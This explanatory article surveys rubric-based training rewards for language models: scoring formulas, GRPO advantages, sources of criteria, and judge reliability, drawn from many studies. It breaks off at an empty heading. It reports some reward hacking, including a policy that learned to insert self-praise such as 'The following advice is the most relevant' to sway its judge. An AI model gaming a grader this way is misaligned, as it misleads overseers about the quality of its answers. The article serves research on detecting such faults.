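# Where rubric-based rewards help language models and where they struggle

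## How a rubric becomes a training reward

A rubric-based reward is a score for training a language model on tasks where no program can tell a good answer from a bad one. A second language model checks each answer against a list of written criteria, a formula turns its verdicts into a number, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The method extends an older one that works very well for mathematics and code, where the model can attempt a problem many times and a short program checks every attempt by comparing the final number with the known solution or running the code against its tests. Researchers call the result of such an exact check a verifiable reward. The check takes little compute, gives the same result each time it runs on the same answer, and leaves the model few ways to score without solving the problem. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, attributes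 much of the recent progress in reasoning models to verifiable rewards.

Most of what people ask a chatbot has no such check. In a 2025 count by Chatterji and colleagues, which *How2Everything* (2026) reproduces, programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT conversations, compared with 10.6% for editing or critiquing a text, 10.2% for tutoring and 8.5% for how-to advice. The programming share is higher but still small in two public collections of chats, at 8.8% and 13.2%. OpenAI's usage data, which *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) uses for comparison, put practical guidance, a broader category, at 28.8% of conversations worldwide.

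A single subject can include both tasks that have a reference answer, meaning a trusted answer to match, and tasks that don't. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (KMed Team at NAVER, 2026) sorts the training tasks for a medical model this way. Examination questions and diagnosis from a case report come with reference answers. Consultations with patients and clinicians do not, because many different replies to a worried parent, for example, can be good.

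Developers used to fill this gap mainly with preference data. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they would pick. According to Wolfe, this method needs a great many comparisons, nobody can specify which qualities count, and the reward model tends to rely on surface features such as length and formatting. A rubric instead states in writing which qualities count.

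### The parts of a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging an answer; some papers call it a checklist. An answer either meets or fails each criterion, which usually has a weight, a number for how much it counts. The judge is the model that decides whether an answer meets a criterion, and the policy is the model being trained. A rubric can be general, with the same criteria for every prompt, or instance-specific, with criteria that fit only one prompt.

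Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, print an instance-specific rubric for a medical question. A man of 65 kg has severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, and the question asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents. The reference answer recommends about 150, since correcting the whole deficit at once carries risks of its own. Three of the seven criteria are enough to show how the scoring works:

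- The answer recommends about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours ("essential").
- It explains that doctors correct only part of the deficit at first ("important").
- It mentions that the patient's base deficit indicates severe acidosis ("optional").

For training with a weighted sum, Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3.

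### One training step

The policy receives the prompt without the rubric and writes several answers, which differ because of random sampling. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) used 8.

The judge then reads each answer alongside the criteria. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) includes a judge prompt that presents a single criterion and requests an explanation and a true-or-false verdict. If the criterion has several parts, the answer must satisfy all of them, although items after "such as" or "including" count only as examples. Other teams request all the verdicts on an answer in one call, as in *Rubric Dropout* (2026). The medical rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues average 7.5 criteria, so judging 16 answers to a prompt would take about 120 calls with one call per criterion, but only 16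 with one call per answer.

Next comes the score. Write c = 1 for a criterion that the answer meets and c = 0 for one it fails, and let w stand for the weight. With k criteria, the reward is

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

or, for short, r = sum(wⱼcⱼ) / sum(wⱼ). It runs from 0, for an answer that meets nothing, to 1, for an answer that meets everything. The name for this method, separate verdicts followed by a weighted sum, is explicit aggregation.

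In the bicarbonate example, the weights add up to 2.0. Suppose the policy writes four answers. Answer A gives the right dose and mentions the severity but explains nothing, so it scores (1.0 + 0.3) / 2.0 = 0.65. Answer B includes the explanation and the severity but no dose, so it scores 0.50. Answer C meets all three criteria and scores 1.0, while Answer D meets none and scores 0.

The last step is to update the model. Most of this research does so with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an algorithm introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). To compare each answer with the others to the same prompt, GRPO takes the answer's score, subtracts the group's average (here 0.5375), and divides by the group's standard deviation (here about 0.36). The result is the answer's "advantage".

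| Answer | Criteria it meets | Score | Difference from average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | first and third | 0.65 | +0.1125 | +0.31 |
| B | second and third | 0.50 | −0.0375 | −0.10 |
| C | all three | 1.00 | +0.4625 | +1.29 |
| D | none | 0 | −0.5375 | −1.50 |

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Two other terms in the algorithm keep each update small and the policy close to its starting point.

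Whether training reinforces an answer depends on the other answers it is compared with. If C had failed as D did, the average would have dropped to 0.2875, and training would have reinforced B, which never gives a dose. The advantage also applies equally to every token (word or word fragment) of an answer, so the update reinforces the whole text, including padding, even if only one sentence earned the credit. Because the score is a weighted sum, an answer can also make up for missing one criterion by meeting another. An answer with only the correct dose would score 0.50, the same as B. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* identifies this property of weighted sums as a cause of harm in medicine.

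A verifiable reward is the same formula with a single criterion. If k = 1, w = 1, and c is 1 when the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise, then r is either 1 or 0. Gunjal and colleagues use this to present rubrics as a generalization of exact checks. That is mathematically right, but a program comparing two numbers almost never gets c wrong, while a judge reading a page of medical advice sometimes does.

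Rubrics may also contain penalties, which teams handle differently. Gunjal and colleagues phrase them positively ("avoids misinformation"), which keeps every weight above zero. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives penalties negative weights, divides by the sum of the positive weights only, and sets any total below zero to zero. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) credits the answer for each penalty it avoids and divides by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. Apart from the floor at zero, the last two formulas differ for any one prompt only by a shift and a change of scale, and GRPO removes both when it subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. The floor matters because it gives every answer with a total below zero the same reward, however bad the answer is.

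### One score for the whole rubric

The alternative is implicit aggregation. The judge receives all the criteria at once, with labels such as "essential" in place of numerical weights, and returns a single rating. Gunjal and colleagues ask for a whole number from 1 to 10 and rescale it to between 0 and 1. This avoids tuning weights and lets the judge mark down an answer that buries the dose under pages of advice, but it hides how much each criterion contributed. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) gives a statistical argument for separate verdicts, which is that the judge's errors partly cancel in the sum if they are independent across criteria. They do not cancel if they all push the score in the same direction.

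In training the consultation part of its model, the KMed team compared explicit aggregation, which takes a weighted sum of the criteria, with a judge's single overall score. It tested both on the hard subset of HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. After 200 steps, explicit aggregation led by 56.19 to 50.50, but after adjustment for length it trailed by 31.94 to 3.82. Its answers had grown to about twice the length of the others, and they met 89.6% of the positive training criteria, against 72.9%. The team tentatively suggests that a weighted sum rewards every additional criterion met, while a judge giving one overall score stops raising it once the answer seems good enough. Most of the team's configurations ran only once, but a gap of 28 points is hard to attribute to chance.

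### When every answer scores alike

If all four bicarbonate answers had scored 0.65, every score would have equaled the average, and the policy would have learned nothing from the prompt. The same happens when all four score 1.00 or all four score 0. Exact checks have long had this difficulty, since a problem that is too easy or too hard gives every answer the same score. *DAPO* (2025) describes a common remedy, which is to sample extra prompts and discard those that the policy always or never solves.

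Rubrics should have this problem less often, because they allow more possible scores. An exact check allows two, while the three example criteria allow seven, since two of their eight combinations of verdicts tie at 0.50. *ARBOR* (2026) measured the benefit for search agents, which are models that look up information over several steps. In 32–42% of the groups where every attempt had received the same reward for its final result, adding rubric scores gave the attempts different rewards. The effect was strongest where every attempt had failed, because the rubric could still separate promising searches from poor ones.

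Some groups of answers still receive identical scores, however. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to alternate between writing rubrics and answering prompts, with a single overall score per answer. On 100 fixed prompts, between 27% and 32% of groups had identical scores at the checkpoints up to step 800, and 44% did at step 1,000. They identify two causes. In some groups the answers really are alike, so the model can't learn anything from comparing them. In others the answers differ in ways the rubric doesn't capture, and a better rubric would help.

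A single criterion can also stop distinguishing between answers while the rest of the rubric still works. This happens when every answer meets it, because it then adds the same amount to each score. *RuACT* (2026) proposes splitting such a criterion into finer ones and keeping up to three that some of the current answers pass and others fail. The new criteria share the original's weight, so splitting it doesn't make its subject count for more.

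### Three ways to measure a gain

A rising training score shows that the policy has become better at earning the reward. To find out whether its answers have improved, researchers use one of three methods to compare it with the model from before rubric training.

The most common way to evaluate a model trained with rubric rewards is to score it with rubrics again, on new prompts. This score is the closest measure to what training optimized, so it is the most likely to go up. An increase is stronger evidence of improvement when the criteria are new to the policy and the judge is different from the one used in training. For this reason, *Rubric Dropout* grades each answer with both the training judge and a stronger model from another family, and treats a widening gap between the two scores as a warning.

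In rubric-free judging, a model compares two answers without any criteria and decides which is better overall. Human preference tests work the same way, with people as the judges. Both methods can catch faults that no rubric writer thought to list. But model judges have known biases. Wolfe notes that they may favor longer answers, answers in a particular position, and their own writing.

The third option is a test with fixed answers, such as MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, or GPQA-Diamond, which covers graduate-level science. Scoring is exact and depends little on a judge's opinion. Such a test measures whether the model picks the right option, but not whether a patient could follow the explanation.

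These measurements can give opposite results. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical model with a reliable judge, then had a panel of three frontier models compare its answers with the untrained model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it could see the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it could not. The bias toward length cannot explain the second result, because the trained model wrote the longer answers. On a seven-point scale, its answers had gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. In the rubrics the team analyzed, 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for containing something, so the rubric score mostly reflected the gain in completeness.

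Fixed-answer tests can disagree with rubric-based evaluations. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, rubric training in medicine raised a 4-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score from 26.1 to 31.9, while its MedQA score fell from 65.2 to 62.6. For a model twice that size, HealthBench rose by 5 points and MedQA barely moved, although its consultations got worse by physicians' criteria that were not used in training. A steady exam score is therefore weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong, because answering multiple-choice questions and deciding what to tell a patient are different skills.

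### From fixed principles to a rubric for each prompt

Rubrics come from educational measurement, as Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. Their use in training language models grew out of work on safety. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) starts this history with Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a model gives feedback on answers using the same written principles for every prompt. In 2024, Rule Based Rewards turned written rules directly into rewards, again mainly for safety. Separate criteria for each prompt came in 2025, with *Rubrics as Rewards* and with work by Viswanathan and colleagues on checklists for following instructions. Criteria written for one prompt can be more specific than a general principle of accuracy, for example by stating the correct dose of a drug,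 but every training prompt then needs its own list.

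## Where the criteria come from

The writer of a criterion must know in advance something that a good answer will contain or avoid. How much the writer can know depends on the task. Good answers about the dose of a drug agree on the dose, so a rubric can state it. Two good short stories on the same theme may have only the theme in common, so requiring anything more specific would lower the score of at least one of them.

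Rubric writers get this knowledge from the prompt, a reference answer, an expert or general ideas of quality, and they often combine them.

### The prompt

Anything a prompt asks for can become a criterion. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a lightweight college laptop for under $800. One criterion, that the answer recommends only laptops priced under $800, comes straight from the request. Another sets a weight limit of 4 pounds, which somebody had to choose because the user said only "lightweight".

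Requests for fiction yield criteria in the same way. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes a request for a screenplay, with criteria requiring the answer to use screenplay format and name a real quarterback from the NFL, the American professional football league. A judge can check both, but neither shows whether the scene is worth reading. The researchers acknowledge that yes-or-no criteria may miss finer differences in the quality of creative writing.

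Prompts also imply requirements that they don't state. A walking tour for elderly visitors needs rest stops and accessible routes, even if the request mentions neither. People are much better than models at spotting such requirements. RubricBench has 1,147 pairs of answers, each with a human verdict on which is better. Annotators wrote criteria from the prompts alone, and models judged the pairs using either those criteria or their own. GPT-5.1 agreed with the human verdict on 54.6% of pairs with its own criteria and on 82.9% with the annotators'. Across seven models, the difference ranged from 22 to 28 percentage points.

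The difference would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, because the team selected difficult ones, such as pairs where the worse answer was longer or better formatted. In one error, a user had asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The annotators wanted the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it, but the model's criteria checked the arithmetic and so favored an answer that simply assumed 3%. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy stayed at about 57% even with up to 32 rubrics per prompt.

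### A reference answer

A reference answer supplies facts that the prompt lacks. Gunjal and colleagues gave their rubric-writing model a sample medical criterion that requires the answer to name a non-contrast helical CT scan as the most sensitive test for stones in the ureter. A judge that knew no radiology could check this, because the criterion contains the medical fact. Zhang, Feng and colleagues call such criteria "constitutive". Their counterexample is a criterion that requires a scientifically accurate explanation of why water expands when it freezes, which leaves the judge to work out what is accurate. Four judge models agreed with a fifth more closely on constitutive criteria than on the vaguer kind. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, averaged 0.72 for constitutive criteria and 0.61 for the vaguer ones, although the second average is based on only 59 criteria.

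Some reference answers contain very little. One science question used by Gunjal and colleagues is whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and why. The entire reference answer is that it is more soluble in ethanol. The first criterion restates this, but the others, such as those on polarity and solubility constants, had to come from the question or from the rubric writer's knowledge. The question also mentions "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of emulsifiers, and the rubric repeats the word in a criterion that gives credit for explaining what immulcifiers do.

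A detailed model answer has the opposite drawback, since its incidental choices can become requirements. When the task was to build a web form for editing a user profile, the rubric writer in *QUBRIC* required particular field names and a method called getErrorMessage. A form that worked equally well but used other names would have lost credit.

### Experts

An expert can add information that neither the prompt nor any single answer shows, such as which omissions are serious. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) used rubrics written by specialists in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics, with an average of 18 criteria per prompt. In their example, a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, one criterion gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky.

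The same example shows what a rubric writer can overlook. Two answers could earn the 9 points even though one adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other adds a true but irrelevant remark about solubility in acid. Expert time also limits how many rubrics people can write. Rezaei and colleagues had about 3,400 training prompts with human-written rubrics, while Gunjal and colleagues generated rubrics for about 40,000.

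Models do not easily replace experts at writing rubrics. In *RubricRAG* (2026), Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, wrote rubrics for HealthBench prompts without seeing any examples. Its criteria captured some of the general intent but lacked the detail and clinical grounding of the human-written ones. Showing the model rubrics for similar prompts gave the best results.

### General ideas of quality

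General criteria can be used for any task. Gunjal and colleagues tested a list of four: the answer should contain no factual errors, cover all essential parts of the question, be concise and meet the user's practical needs. Few people would object to any of these, but the judge has to interpret them for each prompt.

In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three readers scored Korean school essays, six by students and 24 by language models, on 16 criteria. The models' essays averaged 18.35 points more out of 100, and spelling and suitable register accounted for 8.19 of those points. The models' essays received the maximum score for spelling in all 72 ratings and for register in 70. Students came first or tied for first on creativity and natural phrasing, but the readers agreed only weakly about these qualities. The sample is small and the study involved no training,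 but it suggests a problem for rewards in creative writing, because readers disagree on the criteria that could still separate good writing from bad.

General criteria can serve as safeguards. Zhang, Feng and colleagues trained one shopping assistant on instance-specific criteria and another on verifiable rewards. The first scored higher on average helpfulness (69.7 against 54.8), but it made duplicate recommendations more often (13.2% against 2.8%) and invented more product identifiers (29.5% against 11.3%). After the team added five general criteria aimed at such faults, the rates fell to 1.6% and 7.7%, and helpfulness fell by less than a point.

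### Comparing the sources in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues made the most direct comparison of these sources. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and gathered about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science from datasets that included reference answers. Two OpenAI models, o3-mini and GPT-4o, wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, based on the prompt and its reference answer. GPT-4o-mini was the judge. They tested on GPQA-Diamond and 1,000 HealthBench prompts.

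The main baseline was a judge that scored each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In the version of the study presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, Gunjal and colleagues report that their best rubric method achieved relative gains over this baseline of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. The detailed results below come from another version, in which the corresponding gains were 28% and 13%.

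| Training reward | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-7B) | 8.2 | 30.3 |
| None (the developer's own Instruct version) | 23.6 | 36.0 |
| Plain score from 1 to 10 | 24.9 | 34.1 |
| Score from 1 to 10 against the reference answer | 31.6 | 37.8 |
| Four generic criteria | 24.7 | 34.9 |
| o3-mini rubrics, explicit aggregation | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o rubrics, explicit aggregation | 29.8 | 30.3 |
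| o3-mini rubrics, implicit aggregation | 31.1 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4o rubrics, implicit aggregation | 31.9 | 36.6 |

The generic criteria did about as well as the plain score, so telling a judge to look for accuracy and concision added almost nothing. Instance-specific rubrics did better in medicine, especially when the judge gave a single overall score. But a judge that compared each answer directly with the reference came within half a point of the best rubric. Much of the gain in this experiment therefore seems to come from the information in the reference answer, whether or not anyone turns it into criteria.

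The science result is weaker. The highest score, 38.6, has a standard deviation of 4.1 points over four test runs, nearly as large as its 4.5-point lead over the plain score. It is also only 2.7 points above the Instruct version, which had no rubric training.

In a second experiment, the team trained on about 3,500 other HealthBench prompts. These already had human-written criteria, so the team could vary the source of the rubric while keeping the prompts fixed. The rubric runs used implicit aggregation.

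| What training used | Score on 1,000 HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers, with no reward | 20.4 |
| Plain score from 1 to 10 | 23.9 |
| Score against the reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference | 32.0 |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubric, with a reference | 35.9 |

When both methods used the same reference answers, a rubric led to a score 4.2 points higher than a direct comparison did. The 1.1-point difference between the last two rows means little, because differences of this size can arise between runs. What appears to be the same configuration as the last row scored 37.2 in a separate set of runs. Still, it is notable that the human-written rubrics did not score higher, since HealthBench scores answers with criteria from the same source as those rubrics. Every figure in the table is a rubric score, and there is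 no rubric-free judging to check it against.

The separate runs tested which parts of a rubric matter. Generic criteria scored 29.0, against 37.2 for the full instance-specific rubrics. Keeping only the essential criteria gave 35.6, removing the weights gave 37.6, and removing the criteria about common mistakes gave 38.4. The content of the criteria mattered much more than their weights. According to the team, the criteria about mistakes didn't help because models are poor at predicting which mistakes another model will make, so the generated warnings were not very relevant.

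Criteria also helped weaker judges. Gunjal and colleagues used a model to degrade 3,027 medical answers vetted by clinicians, then asked judges of different sizes to rate both versions. With a rubric, judges more often rated the original higher, and the smallest judges improved most. Rubrics written without a reference answer helped less. When the team trained policies with four different judges, HealthBench scores ranged from 25.0 to 27.9 with rubrics and from 22.0 to 25.4 without.

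### When there is no reference answer

The HealthBench comparison is fairly encouraging for tasks without a reference answer. A rubric that o3-mini wrote without a reference gained 8.1 points over the plain score, about two thirds of the gain it achieved with one. In a related test, rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without references led to a score of 34.2, close to the result for human-written rubrics, and those from a Qwen model with only 7 billion parameters led to 31.9. Writing criteria before grading seems to help a good deal, even when the model writing them has no extra information.

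A model that writes a rubric without a reference can still draw on its training data, which covers a lot of medicine. There is less reason to expect the same result for a question about a company's internal procedures, which the training data doesn't include, or for a story, where no set of facts determines what is good.

The choice of rubric writer also affects what training rewards. According to a survey of rubrics by Chen, Han and colleagues, the GER-Eval study found that one model's rubrics are consistent with each other but differ considerably from another model's. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes two ways a model-written rubric can let a bad answer through. The rubric may lack an essential criterion, so that a factual error goes unchecked, or it may state a criterion so loosely that a wrong answer satisfies it.

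One remedy is to gather the missing information first. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent researches the question, and the criteria come from the evidence it collects. This evidence substitutes for a reference answer, and the method can work only where relevant information can be found.

### Changing the question

Zhang, Feng and colleagues argue that good rubrics are often hard to write because the prompts are too broad. A request to "explain machine learning" has so many good answers that no rubric could list what they should contain, and judges apply vaguer criteria inconsistently. Their solution is to train on narrower questions.

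Simply telling a model to narrow a question can make the question worse for training. One original prompt was an instruction to act as a customer support assistant. The model narrowed it to a question about what resolution a customer had demanded in a complaint email, but the prompt contained no such email. The rubric writer had no facts to work with, so it required an acknowledgment that the email was not accessible and ruled out specifying any resolution. All four sampled answers were attempts to help and failed every criterion, so the policy had nothing to learn from.

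The team's method, QUBRIC, first has four stronger models answer the original prompt, then extracts the key points from their answers. A model picks one or two of these points and writes a realistic scenario in which they are the correct response, with all the necessary facts. For a user who asked what testosterone level is safe for men, the new question concerned an Olympic powerlifter with a reading of 1,450 ng/dL and a consultant who must decide what to do. Ten of the 13 resulting criteria separated the sampled answers. For example, two answers met the criterion of ruling out natural causes and two did not. When the team had narrowed the same prompt without key points, none of the six criteria separated any answers.

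A model writes the rubric by comparing a stronger model's answer with the policy's and turning what the policy missed into criteria. A filter then keeps only the questions on which the policy initially passes between 20% and 50% of the criteria. Viswanathan and colleagues also derived checklists from flawed candidate answers in their work on instruction following.

The team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 such questions. On the difficult prompts of ArenaHard, which compares pairs of answers without using the training criteria, its score rose from 71.0 to 76.5. On the creative-writing prompts it rose from 51.6 to 58.9. Rubric training on the original questions lowered the first score to 68.6 and left the second almost unchanged. Several parts of the method contributed to the gain on difficult prompts:

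| Version of the method | ArenaHard, difficult prompts |
|---|---|
| Full method | 76.5 |
| Scenarios written without key points | 73.6 |
| Rubrics written without the policy's answer | 71.1 |
| No filter for difficulty | 69.7 |
| Rewording only, without narrowing | 67.1 |

The improvement carried over to tasks outside the training data. Scores rose from 50.7 to 56.6 on a test of moral reasoning, from 54.0 to 62.8 on Chinese legal questions and from 64.5 to 68.8 on reasoning about stories, an average gain of 6.3 points. The story test has fixed answers, so a judge's preferences cannot explain that increase. The score fell slightly, from 84.0 to 82.3, on IFEval, which tests formatting instructions that can be checked exactly.

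However, the size of the gains depends on the evaluator. When the team repeated some tests with a newer judge model, the gains fell by about half, to 2.6 points on difficult ArenaHard prompts and 4.2 on legal questions. Each transfer result also comes from a single run.

### Revising the criteria during training

QUBRIC's rubrics stay fixed once training begins, which Chen, Jiang and colleagues note is the usual practice. But the policy keeps changing, and *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the rubric as the policy masters some of its criteria. The policy also develops new faults that nobody anticipated. Rezaei and colleagues cite a model that learned during rubric training to praise its own answers with sentences such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which often persuaded the judge.

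Rezaei and colleagues respond by adding criteria at every training step. For each prompt, a model compares eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version, one pair at a time. It turns differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover into new criteria, about eight per prompt after it removes duplicates. In the limewater example, a comparison could produce one criterion for noting that the test is specific to carbon dioxide and another for leaving out irrelevant details.

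The team also gives a mathematical reason for adding criteria. Let R be the score from the written rubric and U the score from a complete one, which nobody has. If g_R and g_U are the average training updates that the two would produce, then

‖g_U − g_R‖ ≤ S × W

where W is the sum of the absolute weights of the missing criteria and S measures how sensitive the probabilities of the answers are to changes in the model. The reason is that U and R can never differ by more than W on any answer. Moving a criterion from the missing part into the rubric therefore lowers the maximum possible error. The argument applies only to criteria that belong in the complete rubric, and it offers no assurance about a mistaken one.

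In the experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on human-written rubrics, with or without the added criteria. Its rubric score on expert questions rose from 33.6 to 39.2 with the human-written rubrics alone and to 41.5 with the added criteria. Its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 34.7% to 36.2% and 38.1%, respectively. Adding the same list of general requirements to every prompt helped less on every test. On seven of nine measures, the human-written rubrics also beat rubrics that o3-mini wrote for the same prompts.

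The largest gain was on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with another model's without using a rubric. The win rate rose from 30.0% to 46.4% with the fixed rubrics and to 55.0% with the added criteria. Nearly all of this apparent improvement came with longer answers. The length-adjusted win rate was 28.2% at the start, 28.0% with the fixed rubrics and 30.4% with the added criteria.

Other teams train the rubric writer together with the policy. *EvoRubrics* (2026) updates both in each training step. The similarly named *EvoRubric* (2026) uses one model for both jobs and keeps a frozen copy of the initial model as a verifier. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026), the policy answers each prompt with and without seeing the rubric, and comparing the answers helps show which criteria it can meet.

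*AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a memory of earlier training. One model analyzes each answer for signs of reward hacking and flaws in the rubric, and another summarizes the analyses from each training step. Before changing any criteria, the system retrieves recent summaries and records of similar problems from earlier in training. It can then correct a flaw, raise the standard on criteria the policy has mastered, or leave the rubric unchanged.

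The team tested AMARIS on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in four domains. With instance-specific rubrics, GPQA-Diamond rose from 35.0 to 41.6, HealthBench from 22.7 to 36.0, the instruction-following test IFBench from 28.2 to 37.2 and WritingBench from 45.2 to 59.8. A single general rubric for each domain did about as well, scoring 41.1, 35.6, 36.4 and 60.4 on the same benchmarks. General criteria can therefore work well, despite the failure of the four generic ones, if they address faults that the policy actually shows.

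Wu and colleagues also tested whether the criteria need to keep changing during training. They took the general rubric from the end of a run, froze it and trained a new policy on it from the start. On GPQA-Diamond, policies scored 38.9 with the first version of the rubric, 40.9 with the frozen final version and 41.2 with continuous revision. On HealthBench, they scored 33.7 with the first version and 35.5 with either of the others. Most of the benefit therefore came from revising the criteria in light of a policy's answers, and only a small part from changing them while the policy was learning. The analysis behind the revisions uses about 2.7 million tokens per training step, so reusing the rubric from one such run would save a lot of computation. Wu and colleagues caution that the frozen rubric may not suit a different family of models, which could make different mistakes.

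## How reliably a judge can check a criterion

Even a well-chosen criterion helps only if the judge applies it correctly, and some criteria are much easier to apply than others. They fall roughly into four levels, based on what checking them requires.

| What the check requires | Example | What typically goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A program | The answer has at most 200 words | The program works but measures the wrong thing |
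| Reading the answer | The answer mentions the price | The judge overlooks a passage or accepts a near miss |
| Domain knowledge | The dose is right | The judge doesn't know the fact and accepts a confident mistake |
| Taste | The story's ending is earned | The judge has a preference that readers don't share |

Most tests of judges use ordinary model answers, but during training the policy adapts to the judge. In medicine, this adaptation has increased judge errors.

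### Counting and reading

A program can count words without error, but language models make mistakes even on mechanical requirements. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on disputed criteria from instruction-following benchmarks. GPT-4o gave the right verdict on only 61.3% of the criteria about the order of items and 68.7% of those about quantities. The open model gpt-oss-120b did better, at 94.7% and 86.6%.

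Simple programs can check few criteria, however. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, divided rubrics for news summaries, medical conversations and dialogue into 75 parts. A model found none that any of four simple programs could check, such as programs that detect repeated phrases or cut-off endings. Programs also apply a criterion literally. In the bicarbonate example, a search for "150 milliequivalents" would credit an answer that warns against that dose. Some teams therefore combine programs with judges when they train models to follow instructions.

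RubricEval mostly tests how well judges check criteria that require reading the answer, such as whether it mentions a price or keeps to a topic. Pan and colleagues started with criteria that people had written or verified, and with answers from a range of open models. Four judge models first marked each answer against its whole checklist, and the team dropped every criterion on which all four agreed. The judges then reconsidered the disputed criteria one at a time. The 2,034 verdicts on which they now agreed became the easy set. Two reasoning models settled another 1,452, which became the hard set, and the team discarded the rest.

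The results use balanced accuracy, which averages how often the judge passes an answer that meets the criterion and how often it fails one that doesn't. Guessing gives 50%. On the easy set, GPT-4o scored 84.4% and the small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 65.2%. On the hard set, GPT-4o fell to 56.0%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7%, GPT-5.1 72.3% and Gemini 3 Pro 83.0%. o3 had the top score, 84.8%, but it also helped produce the labels.

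These figures translate into a loss of training signal. Let a be the first of the two rates and b the second. An answer that meets the criterion passes with probability a, and one that doesn't passes with probability 1 − b, so on average the two verdicts differ by

a − (1 − b) = 2 × (balanced accuracy) − 1

A perfect judge would give a difference of 1. GPT-4o gives 0.69 on the easy set and 0.12 on the hard set, so a policy would gain very little reward from learning to meet the criteria in the hard set.

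The benchmark overstates how often judges err in ordinary use because it leaves out every criterion on which the four models initially agreed. Some of its labels are also wrong. Two people checked a sample of 160 labels and agreed with 85% of them, so even a judge that made no mistakes would be marked wrong on some criteria.

More surprisingly, the type of criterion made little difference to accuracy. The gpt-oss judge was right on 86.1% of criteria about content, 87.5% about form, 84.5% about quality and 86.6% about style. The benchmark contains only disputed criteria, so style could still be harder to judge than content if it causes disputes more often. Staying in character was one of the hardest requirements to judge, with accuracies from 71% to 82% across four judges.

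Pan and colleagues also compared ways of questioning the judge. GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% when it judged one criterion per call and explained its reasoning first, and 70.4% when it did the same for a whole checklist at once. Without explanations, the scores were 75.5% and 63.4%. The comparison somewhat favors separate calls, since the labels came from judging criteria separately. The method also affected results on a different benchmark, where three judges' scores for the same set of answers ranged from 55% to 80% with whole checklists and no explanations, and from 62% to 74% with separate calls and explanations. Separate calls take many more requests, but they cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as whole checklists for the three language models that Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*.

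### Knowing the right answer

A judge can understand a text and still accept a wrong dose if it doesn't know the correct one. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on several kinds of long text with no guidance, with a rubric for the task, or with reference material such as a correct answer. The table gives the range of accuracy across seven judge setups, including GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.1.

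| Task | No guidance | Rubric | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking research reports | 38–60% | 69–72% | 54–69% |
| Deciding whether a final answer is correct | 40–71% | 41–69% | 73–89% |
| Choosing the better piece of creative writing | 51–64% | 51–64% | not tested |
| Choosing the more insightful medical review | 41–57% | 39–56% | 44–58% |

A rubric barely helped judges assess correctness, because general instructions on what to check don't give a judge the facts it lacks. With a reference answer, the judge only has to compare two texts. The same is true of criteria that state the fact being checked, which probably explains why judges agreed more closely on such criteria in the work by Zhang, Feng and colleagues.

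The rubric clearly helped with research reports, though part of the gain may come from finer scores producing fewer ties. The judges rated each report separately, and a tie counted as an error whenever people had a preference. Neither kind of guidance helped much with insight, and a rubric slightly lowered the accuracy of all seven setups.

### Conventions the judge never received

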